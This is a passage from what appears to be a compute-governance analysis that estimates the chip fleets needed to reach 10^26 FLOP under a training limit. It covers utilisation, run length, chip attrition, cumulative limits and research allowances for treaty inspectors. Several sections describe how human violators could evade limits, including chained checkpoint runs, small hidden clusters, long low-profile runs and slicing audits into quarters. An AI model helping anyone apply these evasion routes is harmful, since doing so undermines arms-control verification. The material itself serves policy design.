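Reflection's MFU figures exclude this stage, but its tests of the finished model allow a rough estimate. The best configuration produced at least 457 tokens per second per chip. At two operations per active parameter per token, that is 2.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about 1% of a B300's 16-bit peak. Utilisation during reinforcement learning was probably higher, because this estimate omits the work of reading prompts and the test ran at most 64 sessions at a time.

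The chips that update the model are also less efficient than in pretraining, because the texts are long. When Reflection trained Beam on long texts between pretraining and reinforcement learning, MFU was 13.7% with a maximum length of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000.

Suppose that four chips generate text at 3% of peak for each chip that trains at 14%. The average is (4 × 3 + 14) / 5, or about 5%, so a fleet running only this workload would need about 260,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If the limit doesn't count text generation, only 2.8% of the fleet's peak counts towards it. But inference-only chips could generate the text, and then only a fifth of the fleet would have to be capable of training.

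None of this justifies less vigilance from inspectors, because a violator can exceed 10²⁶ FLOP with ordinary pretraining at its usual utilisation.

### Training across distant sites

Synchronising several copies of a model inside one data centre slows training only slightly. In one of the 2022 tests, going from one copy of a 530-billion-parameter model to eight copies on 2,240 A100s lengthened each training step from 37.8 to 39.2 seconds and lowered MFU from 56.0% to 54.2%.

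Links between distant sites are usually slower, which matters more when the sites exchange data often. Suppose the model in the earlier example, with 200 gigabytes of gradients, needs 20 seconds of computation per step, and the chips wait during every exchange. Over a link of 400 gigabits per second, the exchange takes 4 seconds, so the chips work for 20 seconds out of 24 and U falls by a sixth. Over one gigabit per second, the exchange takes 27 minutes, and U falls to about 1% of its former value.

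But if the sites exchange data only once every 500 steps, even the slow link adds just 27 minutes to every 2.8 hours of work, and U falls by 14%. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from each operation, but those operations still count toward a FLOP limit. For a prohibition, it is safer to assume that a violator can split a fleet across several buildings without losing much utilisation.

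### Values for a prohibition and for a quota

For a prohibition, U should be what a skilled violator could achieve. The base case's 40% is too low for this purpose, since Meta had nearly reached it by 2024. About 50% of 16-bit peak is reasonable for large fleets. It is well above Llama 3's 37%, and close to what the best run in the table would have achieved over a whole window with Beam's improved goodput (0.56 × 0.92 = 0.52). Using 50% reduces the base-case fleet from 32,500 to about 26,000 H100s.

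Lower compute limits justify assuming slightly higher utilisation. At 10²³ FLOP the fleet is a few dozen chips, with rare failures and little communication between chips, so 55% or 60% would be safer.

A quota should be based on the utilisation a competent company achieves on an ordinary project. NVIDIA's averages of 20–25%, reduced a little for failures, suggest a U of about 20%, which gives a fleet of 65,000. Even that would have been tight for Reflection. A quota based on Llama 3's 37% would leave many licensed companies unable to reach the total their licence allows. But a company that holds 65,000 H100s and learns to run them at 50% can perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 90 days, which is another reason to monitor licensed chips.

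## The time window: how long a fleet is given to reach the limit

Most of the fleet figures so far have given the chips 90 days. Moving T to the other side of the formula shows how much depends on that choice:

N × T = kC / (R × U)

The right-hand side does not depend on time. In the base case it is about 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 8,000 H100 chip-years, where a chip-year is the work one chip does in a year. A fleet of only 800 H100s could do that work in ten years. B200s are faster, so reaching the same limit takes them about 3,500 chip-years.

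For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, or about 28,000 chip-years, to train Grok 4. The estimate is uncertain because it relies largely on xAI's vague public statements.

More chips can make up for a shorter window only up to a point. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, which limits how many chips can usefully share the work, as the forum post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* points out. The calculation that 2.9 million H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a day does not account for this limit. At the other extreme, a small fleet can keep adding operations for decades, so any upper limit on T has to come from economics, politics or the chips wearing out.

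### How long training runs last

Recent large runs have mostly taken between three weeks and three months. Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, like Beam, took about three weeks to pretrain. Glenn Lockwood's notes on Microsoft's technical report give a goodput of 90% on about 8,000 chips and a total of 51 hours lost, which implies a run of roughly 21 days. An Epoch researcher commenting on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* said that large runs often take up to 90 days, and gave Llama 3 as an example. According to a second-hand report by the blogger alby13 (2026), Elon Musk said that a model with 10 trillion parameters needs about two months of pretraining.

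A limit may also count training done after pretraining. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection followed Beam's pretraining with 69 hours of training on longer texts and another 25 on very long ones. With these stages and the four weeks of reinforcement learning included, total training time was about 54 days, more than twice the pretraining time.

Frontier training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 large language models released since 2020, and it attributes roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Very long runs are still rare. The longest in the data behind *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, and dates from 2019.

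Some developers now have enough chips to pass 10²⁶ FLOP well within these times. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they would reach the limit in 29 days at 40% utilisation.

### Why commercial runs stay short

A developer who starts a training run early has more time to train, but one who waits can use better chips and training methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out the best compromise in *The longest training run*.

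Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish on date D. What a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate of g per year, so at time t it is proportional to e^(gt). For a run of length L, the developer buys chips and settles on a method at time D − L, then uses them for L years. The useful compute is therefore proportional to

L × e^(g(D − L))

Differentiating with respect to L gives e^(g(D − L)) × (1 − gL), which is zero when

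**L = 1/g**

Starting a run of length L slightly earlier adds running time in proportion to 1/L but loses progress in proportion to g, the annual rate of improvement. The gain and the loss balance at L = 1/g, which is the best length. If a dollar buys three times as much each year, g is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10, and the best length is 0.91 years, about 11 months.

The best length for a training run depends on which kinds of progress g includes. Sevilla and colleagues got 3.6 years when they counted only cheaper computation (g = 0.28). Including better methods shortened this to 1.2 years, and also including growth in developers' budgets shortened it to 6.5 months. Budget growth has no effect if developers can spend new money on extra chips during the run, because they then have no reason to delay the start until the money arrives. For that case, with better methods included, an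 addition to the analysis made in May 2026 gives 10.2 months.

Epoch AI later updated the growth rates and left budgets out, reasoning that developers can add chips mid-run. It estimated an upper bound on run length of 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2, assuming that methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. If runs keep lengthening at the current rate, they will reach this bound around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029.

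There are good reasons to doubt that developers plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* found that the average run used a chip model 2.5 years old, and found no sign that developers accepted shorter runs in exchange for better hardware. Members of the research group EleutherAI said chip releases come in jumps too large and unpredictable to plan around. Developers also keep their chips after a run, whereas the formula treats chips as worthless once the run ends. The Epoch researcher who replied to the post conceded that companies mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The researcher still expected a bound of about a year to hold roughly.

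The formula also helps explain why real runs can be much shorter than 1/g. With a threefold yearly gain, a 90-day run provides 56% as much useful compute as an 11-month run ending on the same day. A company that can use its chips for something else during the other eight months may well accept that loss. 1/g is best read as a rough upper limit on the length of commercial runs, and 90 days is a reasonable window for a licensed company's quota.

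### When chip production and research stop

An agreement that halts chip production and restricts research lowers g, which raises 1/g and leaves much less reason to hurry. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives results from the formula for both situations. At today's growth rates in chips, methods and budgets, the best length for a training run is about 4.5 months. Under a strict treaty, with assumed yearly growth of 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, it is 740 days. Rahman chose those rates after corresponding with people who drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

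If T equals 1/g, the fleet is the number of chip-years multiplied by g. The table applies this to the base case's 8,000 chip-years.

| What is improving | g per year | Best length | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only (Sevilla and colleagues) | 0.28 | 3.6 years | 2,200 |
| Chips and methods (Sevilla and colleagues) | 0.82 | 1.2 years | 6,600 |
| Chips, methods and budgets (Sevilla and colleagues) | 1.85 | 6.5 months | 14,800 |
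| Chips and methods (Epoch AI's update) | 1.40 | 8.6 months | 11,200 |
| Chips, methods and budgets today (Rahman) | 2.67 | 4.5 months | 21,300 |
| The same under a strict treaty (Rahman) | 0.49 | 740 days | 3,900 |

Under Rahman's treaty, most of the remaining g comes from software. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute doesn't stop AI progress, because data and algorithms continue to improve. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research. If those restrictions worked perfectly and only Rahman's hardware and spending growth remained, 1/g would exceed 11 years.

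A violator might train for even longer than 740 days. The 1/g formula gives the run length that produces the best model by a fixed date, and a violator may have no date in mind. The formula also assumes that waiting to start gives access to better chips, but a violator with a hidden fleet and no way to buy more would gain no FLOP by waiting. Better methods might still be worth waiting for, but a developer can adopt some of them partway through a run. As a reader commented on the forum copy of *The longest training run*, developers routinely save their progress and can resume with an improved method.

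An inspector enforcing a ban therefore can't base T on how long commercial laboratories usually take. The economic argument explains why companies finish in months, but it depends on the progress that the ban is meant to stop.

### Discovery, expiry and late results

The longer a secret project runs, the more chances there are for someone to find it. If the chance of discovery is 20% a year, a one-year run has an 80% chance of finishing undetected and a five-year run only 33%. But the yearly chance of discovery also depends on the size of the fleet, and a longer run needs fewer chips.

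If every chip adds the same small amount to the yearly risk of detection, the total risk depends only on the number of chip-years, so 8,000 H100s for one year are as risky as 800 for ten. A yearly risk that is the same whatever the fleet's size, such as an employee talking, favours a large fleet and a short run. If large sites are disproportionately conspicuous, a small fleet and a long run are safer. Koopmanschap and Barten find that unconcealed facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detectability drops sharply below that. A violator who extends the base case from 90 days to two years needs 4,000 chips instead of 32,500, which moves the fleet from the detectable range to one where detection is difficult.

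Rahman weighs the same pressures and expects some violators, including those training the most capable models, to attempt long runs. The risk of discovery constrains T, but deriving a particular value from it requires an estimate of how that risk varies with fleet size.

The agreement's own duration can set the time window, T. If the agreement expires after five years, a run that passes the limit in year six does not violate it. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limit. However, developers who expect the agreement to lapse can use its final period to prepare. A fixed term also has no effect on T if the parties keep renewing it. The draft *International Agreement* has no end date because it is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous.

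A run that exceeds the limit may not be worth having if it finishes late. Suppose lawful developers train up to the limit with the latest methods, which improve by 50% a year as in Rahman's treaty scenario, while a violator uses ten times the limit but keeps the methods available at the start. After 5.7 years, a lawful run would be just as good, because 1.5 to the power of 5.7 is about 10.

This sets a minimum fleet size for getting ahead of lawful developers. After T years, the violator's total must exceed C × e^(gT), where g is now the rate of progress in methods alone. The fleet needed is therefore C × e^(gT) / (R × U × T), which is smallest when T = 1/g, or about 2.5 years. In the base case, this minimum is 8,800 H100s. A smaller fleet could still break the limit, but its model would always be behind what others could train legally.

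This gives an inspector only limited reassurance. The calculation doesn't apply to a violator who switches to better methods partway through, and if research really has stopped, lawful developers don't catch up. A state might also want the model for reasons that have little to do with being ahead.

### Chips that fail and can't be replaced

A fleet shrinks as its chips fail if its owner cannot buy new ones. In a country where every new accelerator goes to a monitored site, a violator is limited to chips hidden before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if authorities fully control new chips, they only need to search for hidden ones when the agreement starts.

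Let N₀ be the number of chips at the start and δ the fraction of the remaining chips that fail permanently per year, treated as a continuous rate. After t years, N₀ × e^(−δt) chips are left. Each of them supplies R × U operations per unit of time, so adding up their work from the start to time T gives

**Total compute = N₀ × R × U × (1 − e^(−δT)) / δ**

Here R has to be in operations per year if δ is a yearly rate. When T is short, the last fraction is almost equal to T, which gives back the original formula. As T grows, e^(−δT) approaches zero, and the total approaches a ceiling of

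N₀ × R × U / δ

A fleet that shrinks at a rate of δ per year can therefore never do more total computation than it would in 1/δ years at full strength. If δ is 10%, the limit is ten years of full-strength computation, even if the last chip runs for fifty years.

Meta's record of interruptions to Llama 3 gives a starting point for δ. From it, Rahman calculates about one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, which is about 0.17 failures per chip in a year of 8,766 hours. If each failure had destroyed a chip, δ would be 17%, half the fleet would be gone after four years, and the ceiling would be 5.8 years of full-strength work.

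A fleet would then have to start with at least 8,000 / 5.8, or about 1,400, H100s to ever reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

But 17% is almost certainly too high for permanent losses. Some failures have nothing to do with the chip, and technicians can fix others by restarting a machine or changing a cable. These failures already lower goodput, and therefore U, so including them in δ would count them twice. If three in ten failures were permanent, δ would be about 5%. The table gives the number of H100s a violator would need at the start to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, at 40% utilisation with k = 1.

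| Time window | No losses | 5% a year | 17% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 32,500 | 32,700 | 33,200 |
| 1 year | 8,000 | 8,200 | 8,700 |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,700 |
| 5 years | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| 10 years | 800 | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 400 | 1,400 |

Attrition hardly matters for any run of commercial length. It starts to matter after several years, when it keeps the fleet figure from falling to one chip. All the figures in the table scale with the limit, so for 10²⁴ FLOP the ceiling corresponds to a fleet of 4 to 14 H100s, which is no practical help to an inspector.

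A constant δ is also a simplification. The rate could rise as the chips age, which would lower the ceiling, though a careful violator could counter this by running the chips cooler or taking parts from broken machines. An estimate from 54 days of one company's operations can't establish the rate in year eight. Hidden spare chips don't change the formula, because N₀ already includes them.

For a prohibition, the cautious choice is a low δ, since a high one makes small fleets appear unable to reach the limit. Five years is a defensible window for an agreement with no end date. With 5% losses, a fleet would need 1,800 H100s to reach the limit in that time, and doubling the window to ten years lowers that only to 1,000. An inspector who chose two years to match Rahman's estimate would get 4,200, and would miss smaller fleets whose operators were prepared to take a little longer.

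### One run or many

So far T has been the length of a single run, but a developer can train a model in instalments. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's parameters and the optimiser state, a record used to calculate the next corrections. Anyone with that file can continue the training later, on other chips if necessary. Sevilla and colleagues describe this as a way to change hardware partway through. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* reports a claim by people at EleutherAI that OpenAI switched hardware in the middle of training GPT-4.

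If a law limits "a training run" to 10²⁶ FLOP without saying where a run ends, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, save it, declare the run finished and start another from the same file. After a second run of the same size, the model would have had 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, although neither run exceeded the limit. The extra training might improve a model of fixed size less and less, but a limit on single runs would not prevent it.

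Drafters can close this gap by counting all the compute that has gone into a model's parameters since they were first set at random. T then starts with the first operation and includes every later run, even if the chips did other work in between. The window lasts for the lifetime of the model and its successors, which can easily be longer than any single run a company would schedule.

A cumulative limit also means that a violator may start with part of the work already done. If C₀ is the compute in an existing checkpoint, the fleet for the final run becomes

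N = (C − C₀) / (R × U × T)

Meta published the parameters of Llama 3 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train according to Rahman. A violator starting from that model needs only another 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach 10²⁶, so the 90-day fleet drops from 32,500 H100s to about 20,100. If C₀ is above the limit, the formula gives a negative number, and any further training breaks the rule. Restarting the count when an agreement begins would avoid that, but would allow another 10²⁶ FLOP on top of every existing model. The draft *International Agreement* sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models, which is about 8 H100 chip-years.

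Inspectors would have to keep records covering the whole time window. Scher and Thiergart discuss "compute accounting", in which data-centre operators show that a large enough share of their available chip-hours did not go into a large training run. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s and can explain 98% of their time. The other 2% amounts to 2,000 chip-years a year, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in four years at 40% utilisation. An auditor who started a new tally every quarter would find only 500 unexplained chip-years each time, a sixteenth of what the violation requires.

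## The allowance for research compute

In the base case k is 1, which means every chip in the fleet works on the final training run. In practice, companies also use chips for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research and development compute in 2024 as on the final runs of the models it released. Setting k to 10 increases the base-case fleet from 32,500 H100-equivalents to about 325,000, a bigger change than any plausible correction to utilisation would make.

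### What a developer computes besides the final run

Most research starts with a developer training two small models, one with a proposed change and one without, and comparing them. If the change helps, the developer trains a series of models of increasing size, fits a curve to the results and uses it to predict how a much larger model will perform. These scaling tests can take little compute. Meta's tests for Llama 3 took about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). That is less than 0.2% of the compute used in the final run.

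Larger trial runs, often called derisking runs, use more compute. Some runs fail, and companies train some models that they never release. They also generate synthetic training data and evaluate candidate models on test problems. Both tasks are inference, so they could run on inference-only chips.

If a share s of a programme's compute goes to research, the final run gets the remaining 1 − s, and the research multiplier is

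**k = 1 / (1 − s)**

A research share of 50% gives k = 2, 75% gives k = 4 and 90% gives k = 10. When s is high, a small error in it greatly changes the fleet size. For example, raising s from 90% to 95% doubles the fleet.

### Research on the same chips or on other chips

Suppose k = 4 and the whole programme must fit into the base case's 90 days. The company needs 130,000 H100s however it organises the work. It can use all of them for research for 67.5 days and then for the final run for 22.5 days, or it can put 97,400 chips on research and 32,500 on the final run for the full 90 days. The side-by-side arrangement only makes sense for a company that trains one model after another, because research done during a run mostly comes too late to help that run and benefits the next one.

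The answer is very different if the 90 days apply to the final run alone. A company with 32,500 chips can do research on them for 270 days and then train for 90. In that case k = 4 makes the programme four times as long and adds no chips at all. A company that can move its chips freely between research and training therefore needs the larger of two fleets:

N = max( C / (R × U × T_run), kC / (R × U × T_programme) )

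T_run is the longest acceptable final run, T_programme is the time from the first experiment to the finished model, and k is the programme's total compute divided by that of the final run. With k = 4, a 90-day run and a one-year programme, the final run requires 32,500 accelerators and the whole programme requires 32,000, so research does not increase the fleet size. With k = 10, the programme requires 80,000 accelerators, and this determines the fleet size.

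Large developers seem to move chips between uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that some leased or dedicated infrastructure could prove poorly suited to its needs. An inspector therefore can't subtract the chips an owner currently uses for research. The company with 97,400 research chips and 32,500 training chips could put all 130,000 into one run and pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks.

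### Estimates of k

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from press reports on documents shown to investors. According to these reports, the company's 2024 spending was $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" (spread in the accounts) over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates "training" from "research", so Epoch AI added them together, giving $5 billion for research and development.

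Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs. The largest was GPT-4.5's, for which it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Combining all the low values gives about $130 million and combining the high ones about $1.2 billion, so this run is a large source of uncertainty. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP and converted them to dollars. Final runs came to roughly $500 million in total, or 9.6% of the $5 billion.

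The estimate of k depends less on the amortisation guess than on the cost of GPT-4.5. k would be about 8 if the $1 billion had been the full research bill, and about 12 with three years of amortisation. The investor documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections.

Two later estimates cover the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares a year of each company's research and development spending with the estimated cost of the models it released over a year starting one quarter later. By this estimate, final runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

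The MiniMax number depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose estimated training cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, though this understates the share because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's figure covers only compute services bought from other companies. If Z.ai also did research on its own machines, the true k is higher.

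| Developer and period | R&D compute | Share in final runs | k | Inference for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 | excluded ($1.8 billion) |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 | excluded |
| Z.ai, H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 | excluded |
| Anthropic, H1 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | not disclosed | unknown | excluded ($2.4 billion) |
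| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | not disclosed | not disclosed | unknown | excluded |

The Anthropic row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of it on serving customers. The outlet estimates that free access to Claude accounted for at most another $640 million, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use.

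The formula needs the share of the development programme that goes to everything except final runs, which Anthropic doesn't disclose. Gan estimates that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers. Setting s = 0.73 would give k = 3.7, but this would be wrong because the 73% includes the final runs themselves, as well as free users and the company's own use of Claude. Counting customer use would distort the OpenAI estimate too, because adding its $1.8 billion of inference to the numerator would raise k from about 10 to 14.

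An official could make the opposite mistake with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek (2024) reported that the model's full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. That is 318 chip-years, or about 57 days on the company's 2,048 chips. The company stated that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. An official who treated it as the compute for the whole programme would be implicitly assuming k = 1.

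The FLOP that Barnett calculated for published experiments give a rough lower bound on k. DeepSeek developed five of the methods in DeepSeek-V3, and the experiments reported for them total 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, calculated in the same way as for Beam. The published research therefore adds 16%, which gives a k of 1.16, excluding any experiments DeepSeek did not report. Some of the reported experiments also served its earlier models.

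### From spending to chips

The estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai are ratios of spending. Denain and Wu warn that they may overstate the ratio of FLOP, because research has lower utilisation. This is less of a problem for counting chips, because a fleet has to supply chip-hours, and the ratio of spending equals the ratio of chip-hours if every chip-hour costs the same.

Combining the ratio with the wrong utilisation gives the wrong fleet size. Suppose a company uses ten times as many chip-hours on the whole programme as on the final run, and utilisation is 40% in the final run and 20% in research. In FLOP, k is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and average utilisation over the programme is 22%. Pairing the chip-hour ratio of 10 with the final run's 40%, or the FLOP ratio of 5.5 with the programme's 22%, gives the right fleet size, because 10 / 0.40 and 5.5 / 0.22 both equal 25. Pairing the chip-hour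 ratio of 10 with the programme's 22% counts research's lower utilisation twice and makes the fleet 1.8 times too large.

All three ratios compare about a year of spending with about a year of models, so they should be applied to a one-year programme, not a 90-day one. At 40% utilisation for the final run, a year-long programme aimed at 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 35,000 H100s at MiniMax's ratio, 65,000 at Z.ai's and 83,000 at OpenAI's. These are reasonable starting points for a quota. Using OpenAI's ratio with a 90-day window would give 338,000 chips, which the company could then use for other work during the remaining nine months.

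Even these numbers may overstate the research compute needed for one model, since each company was developing several products. OpenAI's $5 billion paid for research on its video generator Sora and its reasoning models as well as GPT-4.5, and a company that wanted only one language model could have skipped some of that research.

The value of k also changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's research and development spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total compute budget for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly seven times what it spent in 2024, but no one has published a similar breakdown of that budget.

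A binding limit would probably push k up further. Developers with growing budgets could not make their final runs any larger, so they would be likely to spend more on research. If an official kept adjusting quotas to match observed spending, developers would then be allowed ever larger fleets for runs of the same permitted size. It would be better to set k once, based on what a competent developer needs to reach the limit, and require companies to justify a higher value.

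### Should a prohibition allow for research?

The argument for including a research allowance in a prohibition is that nobody reaches the frontier with a single run. Every developer with an available estimate spent at least three times as much on other development work as on final runs. If a secret programme would have to do the same, a fleet of 32,500 chips poses no threat within 90 days, and inspecting fleets of that size wastes effort and annoys lawful owners.

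Technical evidence supports this view. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry researchers who say that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail at scale, so finding the good ones takes larger tests. It also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on how much compute the developer uses.

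The opposing argument is that a violator can avoid most of the research or do it somewhere else. It can learn which methods work from published papers, leaks and stolen files. Denain and Wu argue similarly that if most of the spending goes on exploration, a commercial competitor who learns the results could replicate them for a fraction of the cost. The violator could do the remaining research before the agreement starts, or on clusters too small to attract attention.

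Suppose the treaty's drafters assume k = 4 and tell inspectors to ignore fleets below 130,000 H100s. A violator who needs no research could assemble 129,000 chips without triggering an inspection and perform almost 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so the fleet limit would be four times too loose.

Both arguments fit into one expression. If a fraction m of the research is copied from others or takes place outside the fleet, the multiplier that applies to the fleet is

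k_fleet = 1 + (k − 1) × (1 − m)

With k = 4, moving or copying 90% of the research lowers the multiplier to 1.3 and the base-case fleet from 130,000 chips to about 42,000. At 95%, the multiplier is 1.15 and the fleet is about 37,000 chips. The disagreement is therefore mostly about m, the share of research that is moved or copied.

The spending data are weak evidence on m. If companies behind the frontier could copy most of what they needed, they should devote a larger share of their compute to final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to learn from them. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive. Even MiniMax's k was above 4, far from 1. But MiniMax and Z.ai were trying to sell competitive products, so they had to find improvements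 that others didn't have. A violator who only wants to use a known method to train past the limit doesn't need to find such improvements.

DeepSeek-V3 is more useful here because its developers published their methods in detail. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.788 million GPU-hours used to train it with the 30.84 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse despite being trained on better chips. The paper attributes part of the difference to a more efficient attention method, a mixture-of-experts design and lower-precision arithmetic, although it notes that some observers doubt DeepSeek's numbers. The comparison covers only the final training runs, so it excludes the compute used to find those methods. Anyone who reads DeepSeek's report can now use them without repeating that research.

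A violator would still have to scale the recipe up about 30-fold to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which could go wrong. Scaling tests about as large as Meta's would reduce that risk and would use less than 0.1% of the limit. DeepSeek also says that it had no irrecoverable failures during training and never returned to an earlier checkpoint, which suggests that a well-prepared run can succeed the first time.

### What past innovations cost

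Barnett's study is the most direct test of whether research needs a large fleet. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they build on. These range from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, to ways of spreading a training run over thousands of chips. For each innovation, he used the original paper to add up the FLOP of every model trained for its experiments and to record the combined speed of the hardware.

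He then asked how many of them would have been possible under a strict cap. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting it to eight H100s' worth of hardware. Nine of the 36 took negligible FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

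For the fleet formula, the total is more informative than the fraction under a cap. The FLOP in his table for all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴, or 1.5% of a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A programme that repeated every published experiment in the catalogue before its final run would have a k of 1.015.

This certainly underestimates the compute that the research originally took. Papers mostly report the experiments that worked, and Barnett didn't count failed or preliminary experiments, or later studies that tested the same idea at larger scale. He also left out closed models and post-training methods such as reinforcement learning, which developers now give much more compute than they used to. But the shortfall would have to be enormous to justify k = 4. If unreported work had used twenty times as much compute as the published experiments, the total would be about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP,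 and k would be 1.3.

This seems to conflict with the spending data, in which research accounts for several times as much as final runs. The most likely explanation is that the two measure different things. A company's spending includes synthetic data, abandoned products and many experiments that its rivals are also running, while the catalogue covers only ideas that worked and became public, which are the only ones that matter to someone who wants to copy.

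The study's hardware analysis is weaker than its FLOP analysis because Barnett could find the hardware used for only 23 of the 36 innovations. The missing 13 include some of the most compute-intensive recent ones, such as multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several words ahead. On the other hand, he points out that researchers under a cap could run their chips for longer or design experiments that use less compute, so his fractions overstate how much a cap would block.

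The compute needed for research has also been growing, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that took a measurable amount. If that continues to 2028, the median innovation will need 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. That is 1% of the base-case limit, so a programme that had to invent thirty of them would have a k of about 1.3, still well short of 4. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, however, one such innovation would take as much compute as the final run.

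### Research on small undeclared clusters

Eight H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation perform 10²³ FLOP. Barnett found a measurable amount of compute for 27 innovations, and 10²³ FLOP is enough for any one of 20 of them. However, three of those 20 were methods for dividing work among many chips, which are hard to test on only eight. Ten clusters of that size could supply the FLOP for Barnett's entire catalogue in about a year and a half.

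Such clusters are probably impossible to find. Scher writes that about eight H100s is more than an ordinary consumer owns but "small enough to be effectively undetectable". He knows of no method that could reliably locate all of them, though he doesn't claim to have analysed the problem in depth. He also notes that a researcher who wants to confirm new ideas at scale would need more chips and would be easier to find, but how much compute limits frontier research is not publicly known.

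Governments could forbid the research itself. *Article VIII* of the draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It would ban research that improves the methods or efficiency of frontier AI, as well as research into training methods that work across scattered or consumer hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold back AI progress for more than a few months, and that checking for secret state research programmes could be as hard as inspecting hardware. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

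Such a ban does not justify a higher k. A violator who obeyed the research ban could still use every method published before it took effect, and those are enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It could also use stolen methods, and Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect.

AI systems that do research would further weaken the case for an allowance. At present a secret programme needs scarce experts as well as chips. Scher expects that once models can do most of the research, compute alone will be enough. The inference those models use would then be part of k, and might be a large part, but a violator could spread it over many small sites or run it on inference-only chips.

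For a prohibition, k should therefore be 1. One could argue from the data for 1.1 or 1.3, but that range is smaller than the uncertainty in utilisation.

A low k does not address every way a violator could split the work. Scher describes one who does forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then trains the model on a large declared one, under cover of permitted work. A search for a hidden fleet of 32,500 chips would find nothing in that case. He proposes that inspectors or automated tools review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for methods that were not known before the agreement. This would detect new methods on declared chips, but not a secret cluster large enough to do its own training.

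## How far the fleet figure moves with each assumption, and over the years

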